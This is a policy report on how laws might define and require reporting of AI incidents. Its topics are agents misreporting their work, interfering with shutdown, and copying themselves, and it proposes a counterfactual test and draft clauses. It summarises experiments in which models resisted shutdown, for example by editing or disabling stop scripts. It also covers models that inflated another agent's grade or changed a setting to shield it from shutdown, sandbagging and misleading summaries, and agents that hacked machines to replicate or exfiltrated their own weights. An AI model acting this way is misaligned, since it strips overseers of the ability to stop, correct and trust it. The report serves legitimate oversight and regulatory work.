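1. A developer must report an incident if an AI system gives an account of its work to a person or an automated check responsible for overseeing it, and the account contradicts the logs or leaves out something that its instructions required it to mention.
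2. This applies only if a reasonable overseer who relied on the account would have failed to stop, correct or investigate something that affects the system's controls, monitoring, shutdown or safety testing.
3. The developer must count all other mismatches that affect the result of a task, and report the totals every three months.
4. The developer must instruct its systems to mention failures and obstacles that affect the result.
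5. Written reasoning counts as a log, and not as an account.
6. If the system deletes, alters or disables a log without authorisation, the gap counts as a contradiction. The developer must record every other gap and its cause.

The overseer can work for the developer or for a customer, but a developer could report a customer's incident only after learning of it. The rule does not require a finding about purpose. The morning report's claim of a six o'clock stop is reportable whether or not the engineer believed it.

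An agent that ran four thousand commands overnight has to leave nearly all of them out of a five-line summary. Under this rule, it can omit a download that failed twice and then worked, because the failures didn't affect the result. The missing spreadsheet did affect the result, so omitting it from the summary goes into the quarterly count. Omitting an edit to the stop script requires a separate report. People will dispute the cases in between, such as a summary that reads "made minor changes to the schedule". A fairly good test for these is whether a reasonable overseer would have looked at the script if the summary had described the edit plainly.

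If a full disk stops logging on Tuesday night, nobody can check Wednesday's report against the logs. A rule that treated every gap in the logs as deception would cover a lot of ordinary poor maintenance, while a rule that ignored gaps would again give developers a reason to log less. Recording the cause of each gap is a compromise, and a regulator who saw that gaps kept occurring on nights when agents misbehaved would know to ask about them. Logs can also be wrong. An agent may truthfully report that it stopped at six while the log shows seven because the server missed the clock change. The developer would have to investigate the contradiction, but could explain it in one line.

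An agent can make an honest error by misreading its own results. A single mismatch between a report and the actual result is rarely enough to tell why it happened, but a large number can be more informative. As a hypothetical example, suppose two agents each attempt 1,000 tasks, succeed at 900, fail at 100, and report 30 results wrongly.

| | Failures reported as successes | Successes reported as failures |
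|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 3 of 100 (3%) | 27 of 900 (3%) |
| Agent B | 29 of 100 (29%) | 1 of 900 (0.1%) |

Agent A makes mistakes at the same rate in both directions, while nearly all of Agent B's mistakes make its work look better. Both agents make the same total number of mistakes, so a quarterly report should give the rate in each direction. B's pattern may still have an innocent explanation, such as the agent assuming a task succeeded unless it sees an error message. The developer needs to fix the problem either way, so a reporting rule doesn't have to depend on whether B is dishonest, though a fine for deception would require more evidence.

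The rule does not make the silent reasoning in the Google run reportable. If the model had claimed in a note that it solved the task properly, but the logs showed a shortcut, the mismatch would count. Without a note, the instruction to mention failures might not cover the shortcut, because a shortcut that earns full marks doesn't look like a failure. The developer should also name shortcuts in the instruction.

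The rule doesn't cover deliberate underperformance at all. If a model deliberately answers a chemistry question wrongly and accurately reports the answer it gave, its account matches its logs. The IDAIS line covers this case better than any of the statutory texts, because it refers to what designers and regulators misunderstand and doesn't require a false statement. A drafter could apply the same idea by requiring developers to report any large gap between a model's test scores and its logged performance on similar work. This is feasible for programming, since models routinely write code, but it would be much less useful for weapons, where a developer should have no ordinary work to compare with the test.

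## What separates interference with shutdown from failure to shut down?

An agent can interfere with shutdown without deceiving anyone, for example by editing its stop script and truthfully reporting the edit. If its operator wanted it off at six and it is still running at seven, the operator has the same problem during that hour as if the agent's process had frozen just before six. The difference matters afterwards, because a frozen process needs a repair, whereas an agent that edited its stop script might edit other things too.

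Researchers had to draw this line before legislators did, and they drew it in different places.

### What the experiments found

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. A model ran a command to fetch each problem. Partway through, a message warned it that the next use of the command would start a script that would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

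Thorstad does not find this surprising, since the models had a task to finish and no reason to think the shutdown would do anything but interrupt it. Palisade then told them to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A clearer instruction to allow the shutdown even if it interfered with their current task left Grok 4 at 67%. Resistance fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

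Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law halts dangerous machines, that most models resisted more often when the same instruction appeared in the system prompt. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which are supposed to outrank a user's messages.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, offers a simple explanation, that the models were told to solve the problems and to accept the shutdown, but weren't clearly told which took priority. The team rebuilt the experiment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times under each of several conditions.

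| What the team told Gemini | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and you must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before everything else, and this is how to carry it out | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you | 100% |
| Nothing in advance; the shutdown comes after you submit your answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions. When Gemini failed to comply despite the warning in the second row, it sometimes looked through the files, tried to rename the script or tried to remove its permission to run. Gemini's written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89% of these failures, the reasoning also mentioned that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

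Palisade counted only successful sabotage as resistance, while Google counted anything except immediate compliance. A model that listed the files in its folder and then accepted the shutdown would have resisted by Google's measure but complied by Palisade's. A legislature has to make the same choice, and it makes a large difference, since many of the "failures" behind the 7% in the first row were attempts to hand in the answers early.

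### What a definition must distinguish if each side is right

Google DeepMind regards the experiment as evidence of accident risk, in which ambiguous orders cause harm that neither the user nor the model intended, rather than of a model pursuing its own aims. One commenter on the post objected that the models had still worked out that avoiding shutdown helps with a task, and that this reasoning will apply to more tasks as models improve. In reply, a team member accepted that the models may have reasoned this way about the maths task, but saw no further evidence of a general wish to survive.

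If Google is right, what the operator had told the system is the most important fact about an incident. A definition would need to distinguish a system that chooses wrongly between two orders from one that disregards a clear order, and whoever wrote the orders would bear much of the blame for the first. Grok 4's 67% is evidence against Google's view because its instructions were fairly clear, although Google found that Palisade's wording still worked less well than its own. Almost any instruction looks ambiguous after it has failed, so if some models resist clear instructions, an exemption for ambiguity would give every operator an excuse.

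The dispute is about motive, which a legal definition doesn't have to settle. Under the functional definition of intent, a model that disables a shutdown script so that it can finish its maths intends to keep running, even if it would accept shutdown afterwards. Google's last row is evidence about the purpose of the resistance, but it doesn't show that the resistance was unintended.

A drafter can therefore leave motive out of the definition and let the clarity of the instructions affect the penalty. An operator who gave an agent conflicting orders would still have to report the edited script, but could submit the orders as an explanation.

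### Carrying on, and protecting others

More recent tests suggest that the most common problem is more mundane than sabotage. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of agents at work and asked seven models what they would do next. The recordings came from two sets of test tasks and from real programmers' sessions. Each model could check a digital signature to verify whether a request came from its trusted operator, and could then stop, postpone or refuse.

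Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of tasks, 3.6% on the other and 1.4% in the programmers' sessions. In those sessions, about 60% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine. Kimi K3 confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". Some failures were hardly deliberate. In 18.5% of those from the programmers' sessions, the model agreed to stop and asked for no delay, but then returned the code for postponing.

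The team had also run the test tasks without signatures, so that a stop request was only a line of text. Of the 502 failures in those runs, 77% were silent, meaning the model continued its task without refusing or postponing the stop. The team then hid stop orders in files that the models read as they worked. These orders don't come from anyone with authority, so the right response is to ignore them.

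| Model | Ignored a genuine stop, signature available | Ignored a genuine stop, no signature | Obeyed a planted stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

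These figures are for the harder set of tasks. When orders were unsigned, the models that most often ignored genuine ones were mostly also the hardest to fool. Fable 5's failures disappeared once it could check who was asking, which suggests that many of them came from doubt about the order's source more than from reluctance to stop. A law that punished every ignored stop order would push developers towards models like Gemini 3.1 Pro, which a stranger could stop by leaving a sentence in a spreadsheet. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to the owner's.

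Biyani and colleagues measured what models proposed to do next. No computer carried out the commands in the two sets of test tasks, so the results are weak evidence of how often a model would disable an off switch. Perez also cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios in which models resisted shutdown in roughly 16% of cases, one of the benchmark's lower rates of misbehaviour. He warns that nobody has reliable figures for real use.

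Other experiments test whether a model will protect another AI. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues told eight models about their past dealings with another AI agent, then gave them a job that could end with that agent's shutdown. All eight models sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown without being asked, in some conditions up to 99% of the time.

A later replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, describes the scenarios. In one, the model grades another agent's work, which is bad enough to fail, and knows that the agent will be shut down if its grade is below a threshold. The model can inflate the grade. In a second version, it can also change "shutdown_enabled" from true to false in a settings file. The replication tested five of the original models and found the same tendency, which was stronger towards agents with a good record of cooperation. Some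 rates differed from the original study's by more than 20 percentage points.

*The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Potter and colleagues had speculated about a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". In the replication, the models protected a human employee from losing their job about as much as they protected another agent, which makes solidarity less likely.

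For a drafter, the cause matters less than two features of these scenarios. First, the agent facing shutdown is a different system, so a ban on a system resisting "its own" shutdown would cover none of them. Second, a model that inflates the mark never touches an off switch or disobeys a stop order, because the inflated mark ensures that nobody gives one. Some models, especially two versions of Claude, instead openly refused to do the marking. This inconveniences the operator, but she can still mark the work herself and shut the other agent down.

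### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives bill called the AI Kill Switch Act would be the first American law to give a public authority power over an AI system already in operation, according to Perez. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to make rules requiring these companies to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

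- stop the model from producing output;
- cut off its users;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the system down.

In writing the rules, the Secretary must also consider gentler measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving users to an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider the risk of a measure disrupting critical infrastructure.

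If the Secretary ordered a company to use any of the four abilities after an incident, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, warn operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. The department would then verify compliance, for example by audit or inspection. If the company asked for reconsideration and got no answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

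The bill has not become law. Perez wrote in October that the House had referred it to a cybersecurity subcommittee and that it had one cosponsor, Nathaniel Moran. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, its sponsor and the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants shutdown powers passed before the new Congress meets in January. The bill will lapse if this Congress does not pass it.

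One kind of incident that triggers the emergency power requires no harm or danger: "Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down a covered technology". Yet *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the power as one for systems that can cause catastrophic harm, and *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) similarly describes a power over models that put human life or the economy at risk.

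This phrase doesn't name an actor, whereas the next two kinds of incident refer to "conduct of such technology" and concealment "by such technology". A court could easily infer that the first kind also covers people, such as an engineer who ignores the order to finish his own experiment, or a company that delays following the Secretary's instructions. The sponsors may want this, because a system that nobody will switch off is dangerous whoever is responsible.

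It is less clear whether a broken cable counts. Unlike "sabotage", "interference" doesn't imply a purpose, since people speak of a microwave oven interfering with a wireless signal. On that reading, network faults would have to be reported. A judge might instead read "interference" in light of "sabotage" and require a deliberate act. That would exclude the cable, but when the suspect is an AI agent, someone would have to decide whether it had acted deliberately.

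The phrase also protects the instruction rather than the shutdown itself. A model that receives a stop order intact and keeps working, as most of the non-compliant models did in the tests without signatures, has disobeyed but has arguably not interfered with anything. An agent that disables the off switch on Monday, before anyone has thought of using it, has no instruction to interfere with. If an engineer orders the shutdown on Tuesday and the switch fails, Monday's act probably counts as interference, but by then it is too late to repair the switch. The phrase does not cover the inflated mark at all.

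"Lawful" is also a poor substitute for "authorised". A customer who types "shut yourself down" into a chat window breaks no law, but has no right to stop a service that thousands of others are using. The instruction must also be to shut down "a covered technology", meaning the AI system. The company running the overnight agent wants to end one task on one computer, while the same model keeps serving everybody else. It is doubtful whether editing that agent's stop script interferes with an instruction to shut down the system, although the bill's supporters worry about this kind of behaviour.

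### "Subverts", "full shutdown" and the stop button

S. 2938, the U.S. Senate bill for a federal testing programme, avoids several of these problems. One of its "loss-of-control" scenarios is an AI system that "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms". This applies only to acts by the system, so it excludes the night-shift engineer. It covers subverting the mechanism itself, so a system that disables the switch on Monday meets the definition that day. The phrase isn't limited to the system's own shutdown, so it also covers the altered settings file. It probably doesn't cover a model that merely carries on, because the mechanism still works. Another scenario in the same list, behaviour contrary to the system's instructions, covers that model, but it also covers trivial departures from instructions, such as using the wrong font.

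"Subverts" still carries some suggestion of purpose, as "to subvert" does in California's SB 53. If an agent fills a disk with temporary files and the stop script then fails for lack of space, most people wouldn't say the agent had subverted the script.

Two other texts define what an operator must be able to do, but don't mention resistance. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". According to Perez, that meant stopping the model's training, the model itself and every derivative the developer controlled. Developers would have had to state in advance when they would enact a full shutdown, and to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure.

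The Kill Switch Act doesn't define "shut down", but SB 1047 defined "full shutdown". Under that definition, an engineer who stopped an agent but left a modified version running in the next department would not have fully shut it down. But the definition covered only models that the developer controlled, so it excluded a copy that a thief ran on a rented server, and perhaps also one that the agent itself had placed on such a server.

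Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that a human overseer can interrupt high-risk AI systems, which include some used in hiring and medicine, with a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". The article has been enacted, but this requirement doesn't bind anyone yet. If an agent disables the button, or the button jams because it was badly built, that suggests the provider has not met the requirement, and a regulator doesn't have to determine which happened.

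This approach makes sense for a design duty, because a person who presses a button that doesn't work hardly cares why. It is less useful for incident reports, where regulators most want to know the reason for the failure. Perez also points out that the Act doesn't define a "safe state". He argues that what counts as a safe state for an agent depends on where somebody stops it. Stopping the model prevents new output, but other programs may still carry out commands the agent has already sent. Cutting off one tool may lead the agent's program to try another. Even cutting the power doesn't undo sent emails or completed payments.

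### A counterfactual test

None of these texts gives a way to tell interference from failure. This report proposes a test that does not depend on the system's intent: an AI system interferes with shutdown if its conduct makes shutdown within a set time less likely than if it had done nothing.

The idea resembles a model by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad describes. Thornley imagines an agent with an off button that somebody will press with some probability if the agent leaves it alone. The agent can act to raise or lower that probability. Thornley compares how likely the button is to be pressed, but the test here is whether the system stops, so an agent that lets the engineer press the button but has cut the wire behind it fails.

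In symbols, the size of the interference is

$$\Delta(T) = p_{\text{idle}}(T) - p_{\text{act}}(T)$$

T is the time allowed after the stop order. The first term is the probability that the system would have stopped within that time if it had done nothing, and the second is the same probability given what it actually did. A positive difference means interference, though very small differences would not count under a law.

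Suppose the overnight agent's operator orders a stop at six. These figures are invented:

| What the agent did before six | Stopped within 1 minute | Within 10 minutes | Within 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| Changed the script so that it runs at eight | 0% | 1% | 98% |
| Set itself to save its work before stopping | 3% | 96% | 99% |
| Filled the disk, so that the script often fails | 20% | 22% | 60% |

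With a limit of ten minutes, the edit is clearly interference because it reduces the chance of a shutdown by 96 percentage points, while saving the work is not because it reduces the chance by only one. With a limit of one minute, both count as interference. With a limit of three hours, the edit reduces the chance by only one point and hardly counts. The classification therefore depends heavily on the time limit, so the operator has to set the limit before an incident.

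If a broken cable would have kept the stop order from reaching the agent anyway, both probabilities are zero, so the comparison shows no difference. The test also covers failed attempts because it uses the probability at the moment of the edit. Even if an engineer restores the script in time, the chance of a shutdown by ten past six was only 1% at that moment.

These probabilities are easier to estimate than intent. An engineer can restore a copy of the computer to its state before the act, then run it a hundred times with the agent paused and a hundred times while replaying the commands in the agent's log, counting how often the stop works in each set. She doesn't need the model, so it doesn't matter if the developer has since replaced it or if it would behave differently in a test.

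A drawback of this simple test is that the full disk counts as interference even if the agent was downloading invoices and its work had no connection to the stop script. A regulator should want a report anyway, because the agent caused the off switch to fail. A civil ban would also need the functional test of intent.

### Where the test fails

The test fails when a shutdown depends on the system's own cooperation, as it did in Palisade's experiment. The shutdown script would start only when the model asked for the next problem. If the model had done nothing, it would not have been shut down, so the first probability is zero and no conduct can reduce it. A model that removed the script's permission to run would therefore pass the test, as would a model that did nothing at all.

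Revising the test to compare the model's conduct with what would have happened if it had followed the stop procedure would not separate interference from failure to shut down. If following the procedure gives a 99% chance of shutdown, and removing the permission or issuing no command gives none, both differ from compliance by 99 points. The test would therefore treat them as equally serious, even when a model issues no command because it misunderstands how to comply. Google DeepMind found that Gemini sometimes did this because it took issuing no command to be the way to accept a shutdown.

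Biyani and colleagues had a version of this problem too. They put empty replies in a separate category, "no decision". That is reasonable in an experiment, but it doesn't much help an operator whose agent is still running. The same problem arises with the model that marks another agent's work. If only a failing mark can lead to a shutdown, a model that gives no mark protects the other agent just as well as one that gives an inflated mark.

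Making shutdown independent of the agent's cooperation is better than continuing to adjust the comparison. Perez argues that a stop must rest on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or get around. He notes that a model's output becomes an action only when an ordinary program carries it out, and that an operator can stop that program by revoking its passwords or cutting its connection, whatever the model produces. Once such a control exists, an agent that ignores a typed "please stop" has disobeyed, but the operator can still switch it off. The agent interferes only if it tampers with the control. Requiring an independent off switch therefore also makes interference much easier to define.

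A second gap appears when several systems act at once. Suppose two agents each disable the same switch. If the first had done nothing, the second would still have disabled it, so the first is cleared because it made no difference, and the second is cleared for the same reason. The same problem arises in law and philosophy when two people each set a fire large enough to burn down a house. The usual answer is to hold both responsible, and a drafter can do the same by comparing what happened with what would have happened if neither agent had acted.

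### Nine cases

The table applies the two American wordings and the basic test, with a ten-minute limit, to the overnight agent and some similar agents. It assumes that the operator has an off switch that does not depend on the agent.

| Case | Interferes with "a lawful instruction" (Kill Switch Act) | "Subverts" a shutdown mechanism (S. 2938) | Counterfactual test | Should it count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
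| *Crash.* The agent freezes and misses a typed stop order | Unclear | No | No | No |
| *Automatic restart.* The server starts the agent again, as an engineer set it to do | Unclear | No | No | No |
| *Safety-critical step.* An agent running a pump takes four minutes to close a valve, then stops | Arguably | Probably not | No | No |
| *Unauthorised or forged order.* The agent refuses a stranger's order to stop | Not if forged; otherwise unclear | Probably not | No, if only authorised orders count | No |
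| *Argument.* The agent objects, then stops on time | Arguably | No | Yes, if objecting might change the operator's mind | Not if it is honest |
| *Delay.* The agent blocks the switch until it finishes at eight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Advance disabling.* The agent breaks the switch before anyone uses it | Not until someone gives an order | Yes | Yes, if future orders count | Yes |
| *Shielding.* The agent changes a setting so that nobody can stop another agent | Yes, once there is an order | Yes | Yes, if other systems count | Yes |
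| *Carrying on.* The agent reads the order and keeps working | Probably not | No | No | As disobedience |

The test gives the right answer for the crash and the restart because the agent did nothing to bring about either. If the agent had set up the restart, the answer would be different.

A test that counts anything lowering the chance of a shutdown as interference would wrongly cover some honest arguments. An agent told to shut down might reply, "The payroll transfer is half done, and stopping now will pay some people twice." If three in ten operators would change their minds on hearing this, the reply lowers the chance of a shutdown by 30 percentage points. But a good employee would say the same, and an operator would be angry to learn of the double payments afterwards. If the transfer had finished an hour earlier, the reply would be a lie that kept the agent running, and a law ought to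 cover it.

Developers may want a stricter rule in training than a legislature needs. A grading guide in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) counts pleading, bargaining, arguing against a shutdown and playing on the user's guilt as resistance. It doesn't count an offer to finish tasks, export data or write handover notes, unless the offer is a way to postpone the shutdown. A developer can reasonably prefer a model that never pleads, but a statute that made the warning about the payroll a reportable incident would discourage useful warnings.

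### A draft clause

A reporting rule could combine the test with the independent off switch and settle authority, time and the safe state in advance:

1. An operator must be able to shut down its AI system by a means that works without the system's cooperation.
2. A shutdown order counts if it comes from a person whom the operator has authorised to stop the system, or from a schedule which that person set, and if it passes the operator's check of its source.
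3. Before using the system, the operator must record a safe state and a time limit for reaching it. In a safe state, the system, its copies and every task that it started have stopped, except for listed steps that prevent injury or serious damage. The limit is ten minutes unless a listed step needs longer.
4. An AI system interferes with shutdown if, without an authorised person's permission, it makes any AI system materially less likely to reach its safe state within the limit than if it had done nothing. It doesn't matter whether anyone has yet given a shutdown order.
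5. If several systems contribute, the comparison is with what would have happened if none of them had acted.
6. Giving an authorised person accurate information is not interference if the system then stops within the limit, unless that person withdraws the order.
7. The operator must report interference, and must keep a count of ignored orders and of all other shutdowns that miss the limit.

The overnight agent's edit is reportable as soon as it happens. If an engineer had asked the agent to move its shutdown time to eight, the permission in the fourth paragraph would cover the edit. The frozen agent is included in the count. If a server froze every week, the count would show the pattern, and nobody would have to call the freezes resistance.

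The third paragraph follows the practice for heavy machinery. Perez cites an international standard that distinguishes cutting the power at once from a controlled stop, where the power goes off only at the end. The operator would list no further steps for an agent that sorts invoices, but the list for one that runs a hospital drug pump might include finishing the dose and alerting a nurse. The operator has to write the list before the incident, so it cannot decide afterwards that a task was safety-critical.

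Operators would have a motive to write long lists, and a regulator would have to read some of them. "Materially" is also vague. A fixed threshold, such as five percentage points, would be clearer, but people could argue over whether an agent had reduced the chance by four points or six, and a hundred replays could not settle the question.

The clause doesn't cover conflicting instructions from two authorised people, for example if the night manager orders a stop and the finance director tells the agent to finish the payroll. As drafted, the director's message might count as permission to keep running. Most businesses would need only a simple rule that the order to stop prevails until the person who gave it, or someone more senior, withdraws it, though a hospital would probably want a different rule.

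The clause covers only what AI systems do, so it doesn't apply to people who sabotage a shutdown. If the engineer ignores the order so that he can finish his experiment, his employer can discipline him, and an outsider who breaks into the controls probably commits a computer crime already. An operator who privately tells its agent to resist the developer's attempts to stop it is a harder case, because the agent has permission from an authorised person and so the fourth paragraph doesn't apply. If the law also gives the developer or a public authority the power to order a shutdown, it should add that no operator can permit an agent to resist that order.

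## What separates forbidden self-replication from ordinary copying?

An off switch stops only the copies that its owner knows about. Suppose the overnight agent has started a second copy of itself on a rented server. If the engineer doesn't know about it and shuts down only the first copy, the second will keep working through the invoices. But AI companies copy models all day, usually without anyone approving each copy, so a ban on all copying would shut down nearly every AI service.

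### What a working copy needs

An AI agent needs its weights, a program that runs them, and another program, usually called a harness, that carries out the commands in the model's output and feeds the results back to the model. It also needs computing power, usually graphics chips with plenty of memory, and credentials, such as passwords and account keys, for logging in to other machines or paying for things.

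All of this is fairly cheap. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) used a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters. Its weights take up about 119 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and it runs on two chips that rent for $5 to $8 an hour. Smaller Qwen models run on one chip for $1 to $2 an hour.

Some agents don't hold any model weights. Their harness runs on a customer's computer and uses an account key to send each request to a model that the developer runs elsewhere. Copying such an agent requires only the harness, its instructions and a working key.

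AI models are lawfully copied all the time. Whenever a company starts a model, a machine copies the weights from storage into a chip's memory, and a popular service does this on many machines. Scaling software starts extra copies when traffic rises and removes them when it falls. Companies also keep backups, as well as standby copies that take over when the main one fails. Anyone may download a model whose developer has published its weights, and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) usually starts from a copy.

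The law would sometimes require a copy to exist. For example, an emergency order under the AI Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House bill, could require a company to preserve a model's weights.

The overlap makes replication hard to detect as well as to define. Air and colleagues point out that large transfers of weights and new model servers are routine in the industry. In their experiments, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while the typical company takes ten days to detect an intruder.

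### What researchers have tested

In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that two openly available models could create a live, separate copy of themselves, one in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. In a follow-up, a smaller model with 32 billion parameters succeeded 70% of the time. Air and colleagues note that it had direct access to the target machine, so it didn't have to break in.

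The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) divided self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights, installing them on new hardware, and staying there. On 15 of 20 families of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had better than even odds of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This is less alarming than it sounds, because if ten independent attempts give even odds of one success, a single attempt succeeds only about 7% of the time, and four such steps in a row would all succeed about once in 50,000 tries. A real agent can retry a failed step, so its odds would be better, but RepliBench scored the parts separately and its results don't show how much better.

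Air and colleagues at Palisade Research told an agent to break into another machine and set up a complete working copy of itself there. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered questions. A 122-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded in 19% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. It refused 62% of the time, so its success rate over all runs was 7%. A newer Qwen model with only 27 billion parameters succeeded in 33% of the runs in which it didn't refuse.

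In their longest demonstration, that smaller model started on a rented server in Canada and copied itself to others in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy received the original instructions and attacked the next machine. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human intervened after the first prompt.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 81%, but it installed Qwen's weights instead of copying itself. Anthropic runs Claude on its own machines, and the agent had no access to Claude's weights.

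In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm (a program that spreads between computers) around an openly available model. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. It spread to an average of 20.4 machines (62%). Machines with a suitable chip received a copy of the model, while the others received only the agent's program and sent their queries to a captured machine that had the model.

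The latest test caused a public argument. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a post for Anthropic, warn that small models may be able to spread across cheap household devices within months. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes the test, which used a simulated network of eight such devices. A larger open model, GLM-5.2, reached all eight in four of five trials, while smaller models completed individual steps but not the whole sequence.

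GLM-5.2 wasn't copying itself either. It was installing Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) adds that the directing model ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small for it.

| Test | What the researchers supplied | What the system had to do |
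|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Access to the target machine | Start a working copy of itself |
| RepliBench | A separate starting point for each part | Complete one part at a time |
| Air and colleagues | The order to replicate, the target's address, one easy weakness, suitable chips | Break in, then install a working copy |
| Guan and colleagues | A purpose-built harness, a network with known weaknesses | Find targets, break in and spread |
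| Zhou and Freeman | The order to spread, devices that needed no login, a server for the directing model | Find devices and set up a smaller model on each |

Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic had engineered its experiment to succeed. He noted that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents were instructed to spread, and that the devices had no passwords. Zhou and Freeman themselves treat the result as an upper bound. Kurtzer's points matter a good deal for predicting when such a worm might work in a real home, but they matter less for a definition, which has to classify a copy however easy it was to make.

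These tests are also weak evidence of whether systems replicate unasked. Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Systems have attempted it in contrived settings. After researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, it copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training.

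Air and colleagues also cite an experiment that is harder for drafters to deal with. Zhang and colleagues gave models control of a cluster, a group of machines with software for running many copies of a program, and put the models under operational pressure. More than half of the models tried to replicate. An agent that starts extra copies because a service is overloaded may be doing the same thing that scaling software routinely does.

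Companies have meanwhile given self-replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy no longer lists it among the capabilities that trigger stronger safeguards, and under OpenAI's policy it can no longer hold up a release.

### A precedent from computer viruses

Legislators have dealt with self-copying programs before. Section 502 of California's Penal Code makes it a crime to knowingly introduce a "computer contaminant" into a computer or network. The term covers instructions "designed to modify, damage, destroy, record, or transmit information" without "the intent or permission of the owner of the information". Its main examples are viruses and worms, which the section describes as "self-replicating or self-propagating".

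The reference to permission is useful because copying alone doesn't make a program a contaminant. A company's software may lawfully copy itself to every laptop in the building to install an update, but the same program is a contaminant if it does this on a stranger's network without permission.

The phrase "designed to" fits an ordinary virus, because an expert can read the code and see its purpose. It also fits the worm that Guan and colleagues built, whose harness exists to help it spread. It is harder to apply to Palisade's agents, which used general-purpose models, mostly with ordinary coding software. The only thing designed for replication was a prompt in English, and a court might or might not regard that as a set of "computer instructions".

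The wording does not cover an agent that copies itself on its own initiative, because nobody designed it to do so or knowingly introduced the copy. The Texas law that depends on a developer's intentions has the same gap.

Robert Morris's worm shows where a mental element can be useful. In 1988 Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself far more often than he had expected and crashed computers across the early internet. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, holding that prosecutors had to prove he intended to access computers without authorisation, but not that he intended the damage. That division still makes sense for a person who launches an AI worm, because he knows whether he has permission to use other people's machines, even if he can't predict how far the copies will go.

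### Statutes about weights

Recent AI laws and bills mostly protect model weights and don't mention replication. California's SB 53 is the only wording below that is in force. It covers "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights, but only if death or bodily injury results. Exfiltration means moving weights out of the environment their holder controls without permission. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, drops the injury condition.

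The injury condition makes little sense for replication. A copy on an unknown server may do nothing harmful for months, which is when an authority would have the best chance of finding it. But the FRONTIER Act's wording is broad enough to cover an employee who opens the wrong file. A better compromise would require a report whenever weights leave the developer's control and let the company's security team handle cases that involve only access.

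Neither text mentions who or what moves the weights. This makes sense for a reporting trigger, because a developer that finds its weights on a foreign server can report the loss before it knows whether a spy, a careless employee or the model moved them.

Both texts apply only to models above a size threshold, and that excludes much of what researchers have seen replicate. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

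$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) \approx 7 \times 10^{23}$$
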